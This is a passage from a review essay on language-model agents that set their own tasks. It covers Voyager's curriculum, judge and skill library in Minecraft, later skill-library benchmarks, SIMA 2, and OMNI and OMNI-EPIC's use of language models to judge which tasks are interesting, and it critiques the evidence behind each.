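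A second prompt asks GPT-4 for a JavaScript program to do the task. The prompt includes ready-made functions for mining a block, crafting an item or killing a creature, along with five programs from the library. Wang and colleagues tell the model to make its program generic, because later programs will reuse it.

The software runs the program and collects the game's messages. In the shovel example, the messages show that the agent needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 receives its old program with these messages and writes a new version that checks for sticks and planks and makes whatever is missing. It also receives any programming errors. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead. GPT-4 writes at most four versions of the program for each task. If all four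 fail, the task goes on the failed list, and the curriculum can propose it again later.

After each attempt, a second GPT-4 instance judges whether the task is complete. It sees the task and the agent's state but not the program, and if the task is incomplete, it suggests what to do differently. When the task is to get a shovel, it only has to check the inventory. Other tasks require some inference. In one worked example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie.

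If the judge accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program. An embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the software stores the program under that list. For the next task, GPT-3.5 generates a suggested approach, and the software embeds it and retrieves the five programs with the closest descriptions. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

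Some stored programs call others. The one that smelts iron calls a program for making a furnace if the agent has none, and the one that catches fish calls a program for making a fishing rod.

### The results in 2023

No existing language-model agent could play Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three that others had designed for text tasks. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. Wang and colleagues told all three to explore and collect as many items as possible. They ran each agent three times, with 160 prompting iterations per run, each roughly one round of writing and running a program.

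Voyager found an average of 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the next best agent. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each tool level.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
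| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The comparison uses only three runs, and AutoGPT's times varied so much between runs that the headline figure for wooden tools, 15.3 times faster, is very imprecise. Only one run produced the diamond result. The gap in the number of items is more convincing, because Voyager found 58 in its worst run and AutoGPT found 25 in its best.

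Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world with empty inventories and asked them to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 trials, taking about 19 iterations on average. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 but usually needed 26 to 36 iterations. AutoGPT failed every trial on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library.

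The library therefore made Voyager faster at these tasks but was rarely essential. GPT-4 broke the tasks into steps for both Voyager and AutoGPT, so the curriculum does not explain why Voyager without a library did so much better than AutoGPT. The most likely explanation is Voyager's judge, which AutoGPT lacked. AutoGPT treated a step as complete whenever the program ran without an error.

### What the ablations show

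An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. In Voyager's ablations, the largest loss came from replacing the curriculum with randomly chosen tasks, which cut the number of items the agent obtained by 93%, to about four. Wang and colleagues drew these tasks from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained in other runs, so every task was possible. The agent failed because it attempted tasks in the wrong order, such as trying to make iron armour before it had a pickaxe.

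This result shows that a sensible order is essential, but not that a language model has to choose it. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed list of ten steps leading to a diamond, which did worse than GPT-4's curriculum, but such a list was unlikely to produce a wide variety of items. A more informative comparison would be with a simple program that knows the recipes and always picks an item the agent has not made but has the materials for. If that program matched GPT-4, the curriculum's main contribution would be its knowledge of the recipes.

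Removing the judge cut the number of items by 73%, to about 17. In that version the software spent all four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, so the agent could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. Some of the loss must come from these wasted rounds, and the rest presumably comes from losing the judge's advice and not knowing which tasks to retry.

Without the library, the agent kept pace with the full system early on, then levelled off, as expected if stored programs matter most for items that take many steps. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and GPT-4 still chose and judged the tasks, the agent found less than a fifth as many items as when GPT-4 wrote them. The agent's progress therefore depended on at least three abilities that GPT-4 had before it started playing: ordering tasks, writing code and recognising success.

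### Is the curriculum a form of novelty search?

Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as an "in-context form of *novelty search*" and cite DIAYN as one of two sources for the idea. Novelty search comes from evolutionary computing. The algorithm keeps an archive of past behaviours, each described by a few numbers, such as where a robot ended up. It scores a new behaviour x by its average distance d from the k most similar behaviours in the archive:

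novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ)

High-scoring behaviours become the parents of the next generation. DIAYN is an odd precedent for this because its reward can discourage an agent from reaching new states.

Voyager has something like an archive, since completed tasks go back into the prompt, but it computes no distances or scores. The software prompts the language model for one task at a time and attempts it without comparing candidates. Researchers counted the distinct items afterwards, but the software doesn't use this count to train or select anything. In DIAYN, by contrast, the reward changes the policy's weights throughout training.

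When GPT-4 writes a task, it almost always chooses the next fragment of text to which it gives the highest probability, following a description of an ambitious player and that player's achievements so far. The choice nearly maximises probability, and novelty affects it only as part of that description. A setting called temperature determines how often a language model picks a less likely fragment. The software raises each fragment's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the curriculum, so a fragment half as likely as the favourite is picked only (1/2)¹⁰ times as often, or about once for every thousand times the favourite is.

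Voyager's instructions favour a first diamond over a bed in a second colour, though the bed is much easier to get and would count equally if only the number of distinct items mattered. They also forbid building, placing, planting and trading, however novel the result would be, because the judge cannot reliably check such tasks from text. They forbid digging a shelter because the designers wanted the agent to keep moving.

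GPT-4 may estimate novelty internally as it reads the archive, without writing down a number, which would justify calling the curriculum "in-context" novelty search. One could test this by deleting every mention of diversity and novelty from the prompt. If GPT-4 still progressed towards diamonds, the drive would come more from what the model had learned about how people play Minecraft than from the instruction to discover things. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. Until someone does, "novelty search" is a fair description of the curriculum's effect but not of its mechanism.

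### Three objections

Critics can object that GPT-4 had little left to discover because it had been trained on text about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the discovery of rotten flesh into three steps: the agent has to see a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill one. The chance of success is the product of the three probabilities. If an agent has a 50% chance of seeing a zombie and an 80% chance of killing it, it succeeds 40% of the time when it already knows what zombies drop, but only 2% of the time when it has a 5% chance of working this out. GPT-4's training made the second step trivial, whereas a person new to the game would have to learn what zombies drop.

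In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested what happens when such knowledge is wrong by changing Minecraft's recipes so that advice from the internet no longer applied. The other methods in their comparison got no further than raw iron within the step limit, but their agent, ADAM, still obtained diamonds. ADAM does not see the names of its actions. It tries each action, asks a language model to guess which items the action needs, and checks the guess by removing one item at a time. For example, if it can still make planks without a crafting table, it concludes that the table is unnecessary.

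This is good evidence that agents relying on prior knowledge can fail badly when the world changes. It also shows that an agent can use a language model without having this problem, although ADAM had some help because it could start each experiment with any items it had already discovered, which an ordinary player cannot do.

A second objection is that the programming interface removes the need to learn movement. In Voyager, a fight with a zombie can be a single line of code. White's example of growing competence was practice in grasping and letting go, but Voyager doesn't need to practice grasping because ready-made functions do it. Yu and Lu add that agents like this receive information that players can't see directly, such as exact coordinates. Wang and colleagues reply that they were not trying to solve vision or motor control, and that Voyager could work with any controller that accepts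 code.

The reply is reasonable, but the missing part is large. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, had ordinary Gemini models play 3D games by keyboard and mouse. Without training on such actions, the smaller model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%. Voyager therefore learns how to combine actions, but not how to perform them.

The third objection is that the system makes mistakes. The curriculum sometimes asked for a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which was in the game, and GPT-4 tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The judge once failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. These errors usually waste only a few rounds, because impossible recipes fail in the game and the curriculum moves on. Wrongly accepting a result could do more lasting harm, because it would add a faulty program to the library.

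The judge's limits also narrowed the drive. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that Voyager's curriculum concentrates on collecting resources because the model could only read text, and lets the agent take images as input. Wang and colleagues had shown that Voyager could build a house and a portal when people looked at the results and gave it advice, so the restriction came more from what the judge could perceive than from what the agent could build.

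### Do agents reuse what they store?

A growing library is evidence of growing competence only if the agent uses the programs in it. Wang and colleagues measured how accurately the software retrieved programs, but not how often new programs called old ones. Some of the programs they published have very specific names, such as one for mining ten blocks of cobbled deepslate below a certain depth, even though the model is prompted to write generic functions.

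In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how often two mathematics systems reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved results that might help with other problems. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The other system, TroVE, stores Python functions. It reused a function successfully three times in 3,201 questions, and those functions only tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square. With its library disabled, TroVE was more accurate on three of the four subjects tested.

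Both systems had nevertheless beaten their rivals in earlier tests. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) traced its advantage to extra computation. On a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3% of them, against 23.1% for a simpler method with the same number of attempts, but each of its attempts used about six times as much computation. With equal computation it solved 23.8%, which is no real improvement. They also looked for looser reuse, in which the model adapts an old lemma, and found no sign of it.

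These findings should make readers cautious about any claim that a library explains an agent's success, but they do not apply directly to Voyager. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that competition problems have little in common beyond what standard software already provides. Nearly everything in Minecraft, by contrast, requires planks, sticks or a furnace. AutoGPT's four successes with Voyager's library are also direct evidence that the stored programs were useful to another agent.

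The technique has since spread beyond games. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces it from Voyager's code to today's skill packages, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task seems to call for them. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), people still write most of these packages by hand. Hand-written packages keep Voyager's way of storing skills but not its drive to acquire them, since a person decides which skills are worth having.

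*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how written skills affect agents' success on 87 professional tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the set-ups, agents also had to write their own skills before starting work, and their success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened what they had written, some spent so much effort writing that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong. Voyager instead stores a program only after it has succeeded, so these failures, if anything, support its design.

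Agents can also improve their skills by revising them. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a score of 60.7% with skills that its system optimised automatically from a generic starting point, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills. Skills that the model wrote for itself without this optimisation scored 42.9%. Machine-written skills can therefore outperform human-written ones, but agents seem to need a way to test and revise them.

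A skill library may add little, on average, to an ordinary memory of past work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law and finance. In one comparison, agents that started afresh on every task scored 0.469 on average. Agents that kept their past work and feedback in context scored 0.585, and agents that also maintained a skill library scored 0.582. The library helped with tasks that required an exact answer or a fixed procedure but tended to hurt performance on open-ended ones. The older GPT-4o stored more skills than the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the size of a library is a poor measure of competence.

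Voyager's own ablation could not settle this question, because the version without a library had no access to its old programs in any form. That comparison was practical in 2023 because GPT-4 could not have read the full history of a long run at once, but newer models can read much more.

Large libraries also create a search problem. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents often fail to open useful skills even when these are directly available, and that results get worse when agents have to search a collection of 34,000. Li and colleagues gave each task its own small set of skills and found that discovery was usually not the bottleneck. Some newer systems therefore manage the library actively. The system in *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how useful each skill has been and removes those that don't help. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a separate model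 to manage the collection and reports 61.2% success on simulated household tasks, compared with 55.7% for the best rival method. Voyager adds a program after it works once and does not check later whether it was worth keeping.

### Later agents that set their own tasks

Later work has also changed Voyager's other half, the self-set curriculum. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent for computer work that can explore by itself. By default, a timer prompts it every six minutes. If it has no tasks waiting, it reads an index of its current skills, thinks of possible tasks and ranks them by a weighted sum of scores on four dimensions. The list must cover at least four categories of skill. The agent therefore uses an explicit score to compare tasks and a fixed rule to ensure some variety, whereas Voyager relies on prose instructions for both.

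SIMA 2 departs further from Voyager, because the agent's experience changes its weights. The agent is a Gemini model that the SIMA Team trained to play games from the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. A second Gemini model proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current situation. A third rates each attempt from a video, on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trains the agent on its own rated attempts. The agent has no library of programs, and its new skills are stored in the network, as DIAYN's are.

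The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. ASKA was first released in 2024, so it is a better test of learning than Minecraft, for which there is abundant advice online. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the same model provided the training signal and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned what that model rates highly.

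A second experiment is more persuasive on this point. The task-setting model chose what the agent practised, concentrating on its weaker skills. People then told the trained agent to advance through the game's technology. It got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour. In another test, the agent practised in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

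SIMA 2 therefore does train on a numerical score, which measures how well the agent carried out a task, not how new the task was. A prompted language model still chooses what to practise, and the SIMA Team told it to focus on skills that would help the agent progress in the game.

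## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: a language model decides which tasks are interesting

Voyager's prompt combines the requirements that tasks be new, useful and not too hard, so its experiments can't show how much the language model's sense of what is interesting contributes. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses simple arithmetic on the agent's success rates to measure whether the agent is still learning a task. Separately, in most of the experiments, it uses a language model only to judge whether the task is worth learning.

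*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a problem with choosing tasks by learning progress. A rich world offers endless possible tasks, most of them far too hard for a beginner. An agent can avoid the hard ones by practising whatever it is currently getting better at, but this still leaves endless tasks that it could learn and that nobody would care about. The paper gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement offers a little progress, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

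Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for recognising trivial variations break down once a system optimises them. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce many trivial results that differ on the surface. DIAYN's reward has this weakness too, as the robots standing one pace apart showed.

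People can often tell that a task is trivial without being able to define triviality. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". They propose using a language model as a model of interestingness, prompting it to say which tasks people would find new and worth learning, because language models learn from text full of such judgements.

This is a better argument against formulas than for language models, because Goodhart's law applies to any measure. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to get high ratings from the model would eventually make the model a poor guide to what is interesting, and they suggest correcting it with human ratings. OMNI avoids the problem mainly by using the model's judgement as a filter and not as a reward, so nothing in the system learns to raise the model's rating. A formula would also be harder to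 exploit if it were used as a filter. A fair comparison should therefore use both as filters, and Zhang and colleagues ran one that did.

### Learning progress from success rates

The agent in OMNI is a policy that receives a task along with its other observations and earns a reward for completing it. During training, the software regularly tests the policy on every task in the pool. It first corrects each success rate t for luck, using the success rate t₀ of a policy that acts at random:

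p = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

The result is zero for a policy that does no better than chance and one for a perfect policy.

Single tests are noisy, so the software keeps two running averages of p for each task. After each test, the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the new value, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. The fast average is above the slow one while the agent improves and below it while the agent forgets.

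The software then reweights both averages with the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but stretches the differences between low success rates. It turns 10% into 0.50 and 20% into 0.69, but 80% into 0.97 and 90% into 0.99. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues favour low success rates because these tasks are more likely to be new to the agent and give it fewer successes to learn from.

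Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two results:

LP = |f(fast) − f(slow)|

Because the difference is absolute, a task that the agent is forgetting also gets extra practice.

Suppose an agent has never made a stone pickaxe, and at the next test it succeeds half the time. If random actions never succeed, the fast average rises from 0 to 0.05 and the slow one from 0 to 0.005. Reweighting turns these into 0.32 and 0.04, so learning progress is about 0.28. If the agent keeps succeeding half the time, both averages approach 0.5 and learning progress falls towards zero, because it measures change in the success rate rather than the rate itself.

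Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues developed most of this calculation for Minecraft in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues later added the correction for luck. The calculation doesn't use entropy, but like mutual information, it doesn't depend on what a task means. Collecting a seventh piece of wood and making a first iron pickaxe count equally if their success rates change in the same way.

### How the language model marks tasks as boring

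The software turns these scores into sampling weights, so that the agent practises most where it is making the most progress. The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring over several rounds. In each round, the software adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate to the interesting list. It presents this list to the model as things the agent can already do well, and the model marks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison.

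In the game Crafter, for example, "collect wood" might go on the list first. The model then marks "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next task on the list might be "place table". The model only rules out tasks that are too similar to one on the list, and doesn't rank tasks or choose the best one. "Interesting" therefore means roughly "not made redundant by a task the agent does better".

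The software multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone. Suppose there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, and the agent is making equal progress on all of them, so that each has a weight of 1. Without the language model, the interesting tasks get

15 / (15 + 90) ≈ 14.3%

of the practice. With it, they get

15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 15 / 15.09 ≈ 99.4%

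About 60 of every 10,000 practice attempts would go to boring tasks, compared with 8,571 before. Learning progress still determines how much practice each interesting task gets.

A separate neural network, not the language model, acts in the game. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on completing the assigned task, and it would learn the same way if a person had written the list of tasks. If OMNI has a drive toward mastery, that drive is therefore in the loop that selects tasks rather than in the network that learns to do them. In DIAYN, by contrast, the quantity that drives the agent is also the reward that trains it.

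### Results in a game, a grid and a kitchen

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players make tools in a similar order. Zhang and colleagues removed hunger and enemies and chose 15 interesting tasks unrelated to survival, such as collecting a diamond. They added 90 boring tasks that repeat the same activities, such as making three stone swords, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which the software always counted as failures.

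Agents trained for 100 million steps, with ten runs for each method, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. Agents that chose tasks uniformly at random learned 4 tasks (the median across runs). Agents that used learning progress alone learned 55, and OMNI agents learned 82. Of the 15 interesting tasks, the three kinds of agent learned 3, 9 and 14.

OMNI agents also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they hardly ever practised them. This is probably because an agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood can often collect five. An agent that practises every quantity separately has less time to learn about iron.

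In BabyAI, an agent moves around a grid of four small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each task is a chain of up to five instructions of four kinds, which makes 1,364 possible tasks. OMNI agents learned 8 of them, compared with 4 when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone and 1 when they were chosen at random. The average success rate over all the tasks was below 1% for every method, because most were too hard to learn in the available training time.

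The third test used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, without a fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent did well and those it couldn't do yet, then proposed three more and wrote code to check each one. The code for slicing a potato checked that the potato and the knife were in view, and then that the potato was sliced. After a million steps, OMNI agents could do 13 tasks at least 60% of the time, while agents using learning progress alone could do 2 and agents choosing tasks at random could do none.

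This last comparison is the weakest evidence that a sense of interestingness helps. The other two methods drew tasks from random combinations of object states, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. GPT-4 was prompted for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and could suggest something as simple as finding the coffee machine. Zhang and colleagues also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled, so the three counts refer to different tasks.

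### Was the Crafter test too easy?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 had sorted the Crafter tasks by comparing it with an "oracle", a fixed list that gives the 15 interesting tasks full weight and multiplies all other weights by 0.001. Agents trained with the oracle did about as well as those trained with GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models can capture important aspects of what people find interesting.

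The result shows that GPT-3 sorted the tasks as the researchers intended. But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 three worked examples of the same pattern. In one example, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. GPT-3 only had to apply this pattern to other items, and a programmer could write the same rule in a line or two of code.

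Zhang and colleagues also ran two harder tests, each for 30 million steps. One added 105 compound tasks, each joining two interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The other added synonyms, so that an agent might have to "gather wood" as well as "collect wood". The table gives the median number of tasks learned, with the number of interesting tasks in brackets.

| Boring tasks in Crafter | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI | Oracle |
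|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 4 (3) | 55 (9) | 82 (14) | similar to OMNI |
| Repeats and compounds | 6 (3) | 67 (9) | 96 (11) | 101 (11) |
| Repeats, with synonyms added | 80 (20) | 302 (53) | 307 (66) | 389 (66) |
| The same, with a revised prompt | – | – | 393 (66) | – |

The compound test supports OMNI's central claim better than the original test does. The Crafter prompt that Zhang and colleagues published contains no examples of compound tasks, so if they used the same prompt here, GPT-3 must have inferred without help that doing two familiar things in a row is not very novel.

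OMNI did less well on the synonym test. The agent received each task as a set of words whose meanings it had not learned, so it could connect "gather wood" with "collect wood" only through the shared word "wood". GPT-3 marked "gather wood" as boring once the agent could "collect wood", as most people probably would, but the agent still needed to learn what the new phrase meant. OMNI's total was hardly better than that of learning progress alone until Zhang and colleagues told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language. Even with the original prompt, OMNI agents learned as many of the interesting tasks as the oracle's agents did, and they fell behind only on tasks that the researchers themselves called boring.

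The language model therefore judges whether a task would seem new to someone who reads English, which can differ from whether it is new to the agent. Learning progress avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent can do. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their judgements of the synonyms after analysing the agent's success rates, so a language model may be able to correct such errors if it receives the right measurements.

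Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model with a formula used as a filter. They embedded the task descriptions, as Voyager does with descriptions of its programs, and used a standard algorithm to group similar tasks. Once a task was on the interesting list, the software treated all others in its group as boring. This worked as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were only repeats, but significantly worse when they included compounds. The embedding of a long phrase such as "collect wood and stone" can be further from that of "collect wood" than the embedding of "collect coal" is, although an agent that can already collect wood and stone would learn more from collecting coal.

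This is the study's best evidence that a language model contributes something a simple similarity measure doesn't. But it involves only one formula and one kind of task, so it doesn't show that all formulas fail.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

OMNI could only choose tasks within worlds that were already built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) partly removed this limit by having language models write a new simulated world for each task. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code.

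The system keeps an archive of the tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn, each stored as a description and a program. The archive starts with three descriptions, including one of a robot crossing a brightly coloured bridge. To create a new task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves five learned and five failed tasks that resemble it. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, receives these examples and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.

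Claude then writes a program for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The program builds the objects, moves them, calculates the reward and determines when an episode ends. For a bridge with moving segments, it might reward the robot for getting closer to the far side and end the episode if the robot falls. If the program crashes, Claude receives the error message and can revise the code up to five times.

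Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards the task if it is not interesting. Faldor and colleagues liken this second check to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. The check is useful because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive.

If the task passes, DreamerV3 trains a policy on it for two million steps. The policy controls a simulated R2D2 robot, which can drive, turn, jump or do nothing. Training starts from a copy of the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. A success detector, also generated code, then checks whether the robot completed the described task. Unlike the reward, the detector gives no partial credit and does not influence training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit it. If the robot fails,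 a language model can adjust the world, perhaps by removing obstacles, before the software records the task as a failure.

OMNI-EPIC accumulates policies that each specialise in one task, along with their environments, whereas Voyager accumulates programs that can call one another. A new policy can still benefit from earlier learning by starting from an existing one. Over five runs of 25 tasks, agents that started from an existing policy learned 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch.

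In one run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected one proposal as uninteresting. After agents learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it too. When an agent could not push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

### What the archive and the interest filter contribute

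Faldor and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. Agents learned only 5 tasks when the software chose the example tasks at random instead of by similarity. They learned 7 when it left out the examples of failed tasks, and the system kept proposing tasks like those they had already failed. They learned none when the prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks.

These three results each appear to come from a single run. In the last one, besides the deletion, the altered prompt included a new request for rich environments with many diverse objects. Even so, the result suggests that a language model asked for interesting tasks will readily propose ones that are too hard for the agent unless its instructions forbid them.

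Faldor and colleagues tested the sense of interestingness by removing every request for interesting tasks and skipping GPT-4o's check. They placed the generated tasks on a two-dimensional map, with similar tasks close together, then divided the map into cells and counted the cells that contained a task. The full system covered more cells than the version without a sense of interestingness, and more than a version without an archive. But these runs involved no training, and the software counted every task as learned. In shorter runs with real training, the differences were not always statistically significant.

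Another measure counted only tasks that an agent had solved and that a language model judged interesting given the archive. The full system did best on this too, and its count grew throughout the runs. However, every task its agents learned also passed the interest test, so the test didn't change the full system's score. A language model had already filtered these tasks for interest, so this result is unsurprising and isn't independent evidence that the filter works.

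The filter is also lenient. GPT-4o's instructions allow it to accept a task for any one of five reasons: it is new, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful, or not too easy. This may explain why GPT-4o rejected only one proposal in the run described above.

Faldor and colleagues had fifty participants watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed its task. Their answers matched the success detector's only 72.7% of the time, so some tasks in the archive may be there by mistake. Neither this study nor the original work on OMNI tested whether outsiders found the tasks interesting.

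### Do people find the same things interesting?

Researchers have since compared people's and language models' judgements of mathematics problems, board games and pictures. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting competition problems were on a scale from 0 to 100. The squared correlation between models' and people's average ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 means one set of ratings perfectly predicts the other and 0 means it predicts nothing. Between two halves of the group of people it was 0.72, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

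The models' result is impressive, but the set had only 18 problems. One of them, the sum 28 + 13, was deliberately dull, which may have made agreement easier.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also linked interest to difficulty more closely than people did. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty was 0.9 or more for these models, compared with 0.47 for the average person. Their interest ratings may therefore reflect little more than how hard a problem is. Most models also failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings, so a curriculum based on a single model could pass over tasks that only a minority of people find fascinating.

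OMNI-EPIC's models have to judge machine-written tasks, and Mishra and colleagues' results for machine-written problems are less encouraging. People gave moderately high ratings, averaging around 60 out of 100, to valid problems written by three of the models, but no model reliably predicted which of these problems people would prefer. The highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.336, which was not statistically significant. The embeddings of model-written problems also differed systematically from those of human-written ones, so a model that judges human-written problems well may not do as well on model-written ones.

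Better models may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues expected OMNI to improve as language models advanced, but Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no steady improvement in judgements of fun. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, they had people and models rate 121 board games, most of them newly invented, before playing them. Reasoning models generally came closer to people's ratings than models that answered directly, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently closer. GPT-5's estimates of who would win were closer to the results of perfect play than those of the older o3, but further from people's estimates.

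The wording of the question also affects the answer. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and people generally agreed about which pictures were interesting, but when asked simply whether a picture was interesting, both said yes to almost all of them. OMNI-EPIC's second check also ends in a yes-or-no question, although GPT-4o must first compare the task with earlier ones. The original OMNI compares each task with what the agent can already do, and its worked examples include many negative answers, which should make it less likely to approve every task.

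A curriculum needs more than agreement with people. GPT-3's judgement of the synonyms in Crafter was probably close to most people's, but it still held the agent back.

### Do the proposals become alike?

If language models share a narrow idea of what is interesting, agents that rely on them could all practise similar tasks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that individual models give repetitive answers to open-ended questions and that different models give similar answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form only two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

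*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons was 1.86, slightly less variety than two equally common comparisons would give. The effective number of choices in empowerment is the same measure.

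Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the published evidence does not establish a general hivemind. The original study counted two answers as alike if their embeddings were similar enough, and compared them with answers to unrelated questions. But answers to the same question will resemble each other to some extent. Even among pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and people might also repeat the same metaphors, such as time being a river.

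*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It also cites studies in which that training reduced the variety of a model's output, and others in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lost their rarer outputs. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC avoid the loss from repeated training because they do not retrain their language models on their own proposals.

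Both systems' prompts also change as the agent learns, unlike those in the metaphor experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, and OMNI-EPIC produced less varied tasks without its archive. OMNI-EPIC's random choice of an archived task is particularly important because Faldor and colleagues set Claude's temperature to zero, which makes the model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt.

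OMNI-EPIC's longest run, at 200 iterations, moved well beyond its starting tasks to playing football, clearing a construction site and rescuing someone from a building. It also produced clusters of similar tasks. Several required the robot to fetch something and bring it back, with differences that included the layout of the rooms, the number of objects and whether the time limit was three or five minutes. Faldor and colleagues describe these as interesting variations that could make agents more robust. A new floor plan may well require new skills, but adding two minutes to the time limit is much closer to a trivial variation.

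Faldor and colleagues suspect that longer runs could generate new environments endlessly, but say the system could also get stuck in a cycle, proposing the same few kinds of task and rejecting each as too similar to those in the archive. They consider this unlikely, and expect the risk to shrink as language models can read more of the archive at once. A run of 200 iterations is too short to show whether the system would get stuck, especially as the software treated every task as learned.

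## MAGELLAN and in-context curiosity: measured progress inside a language-model agent

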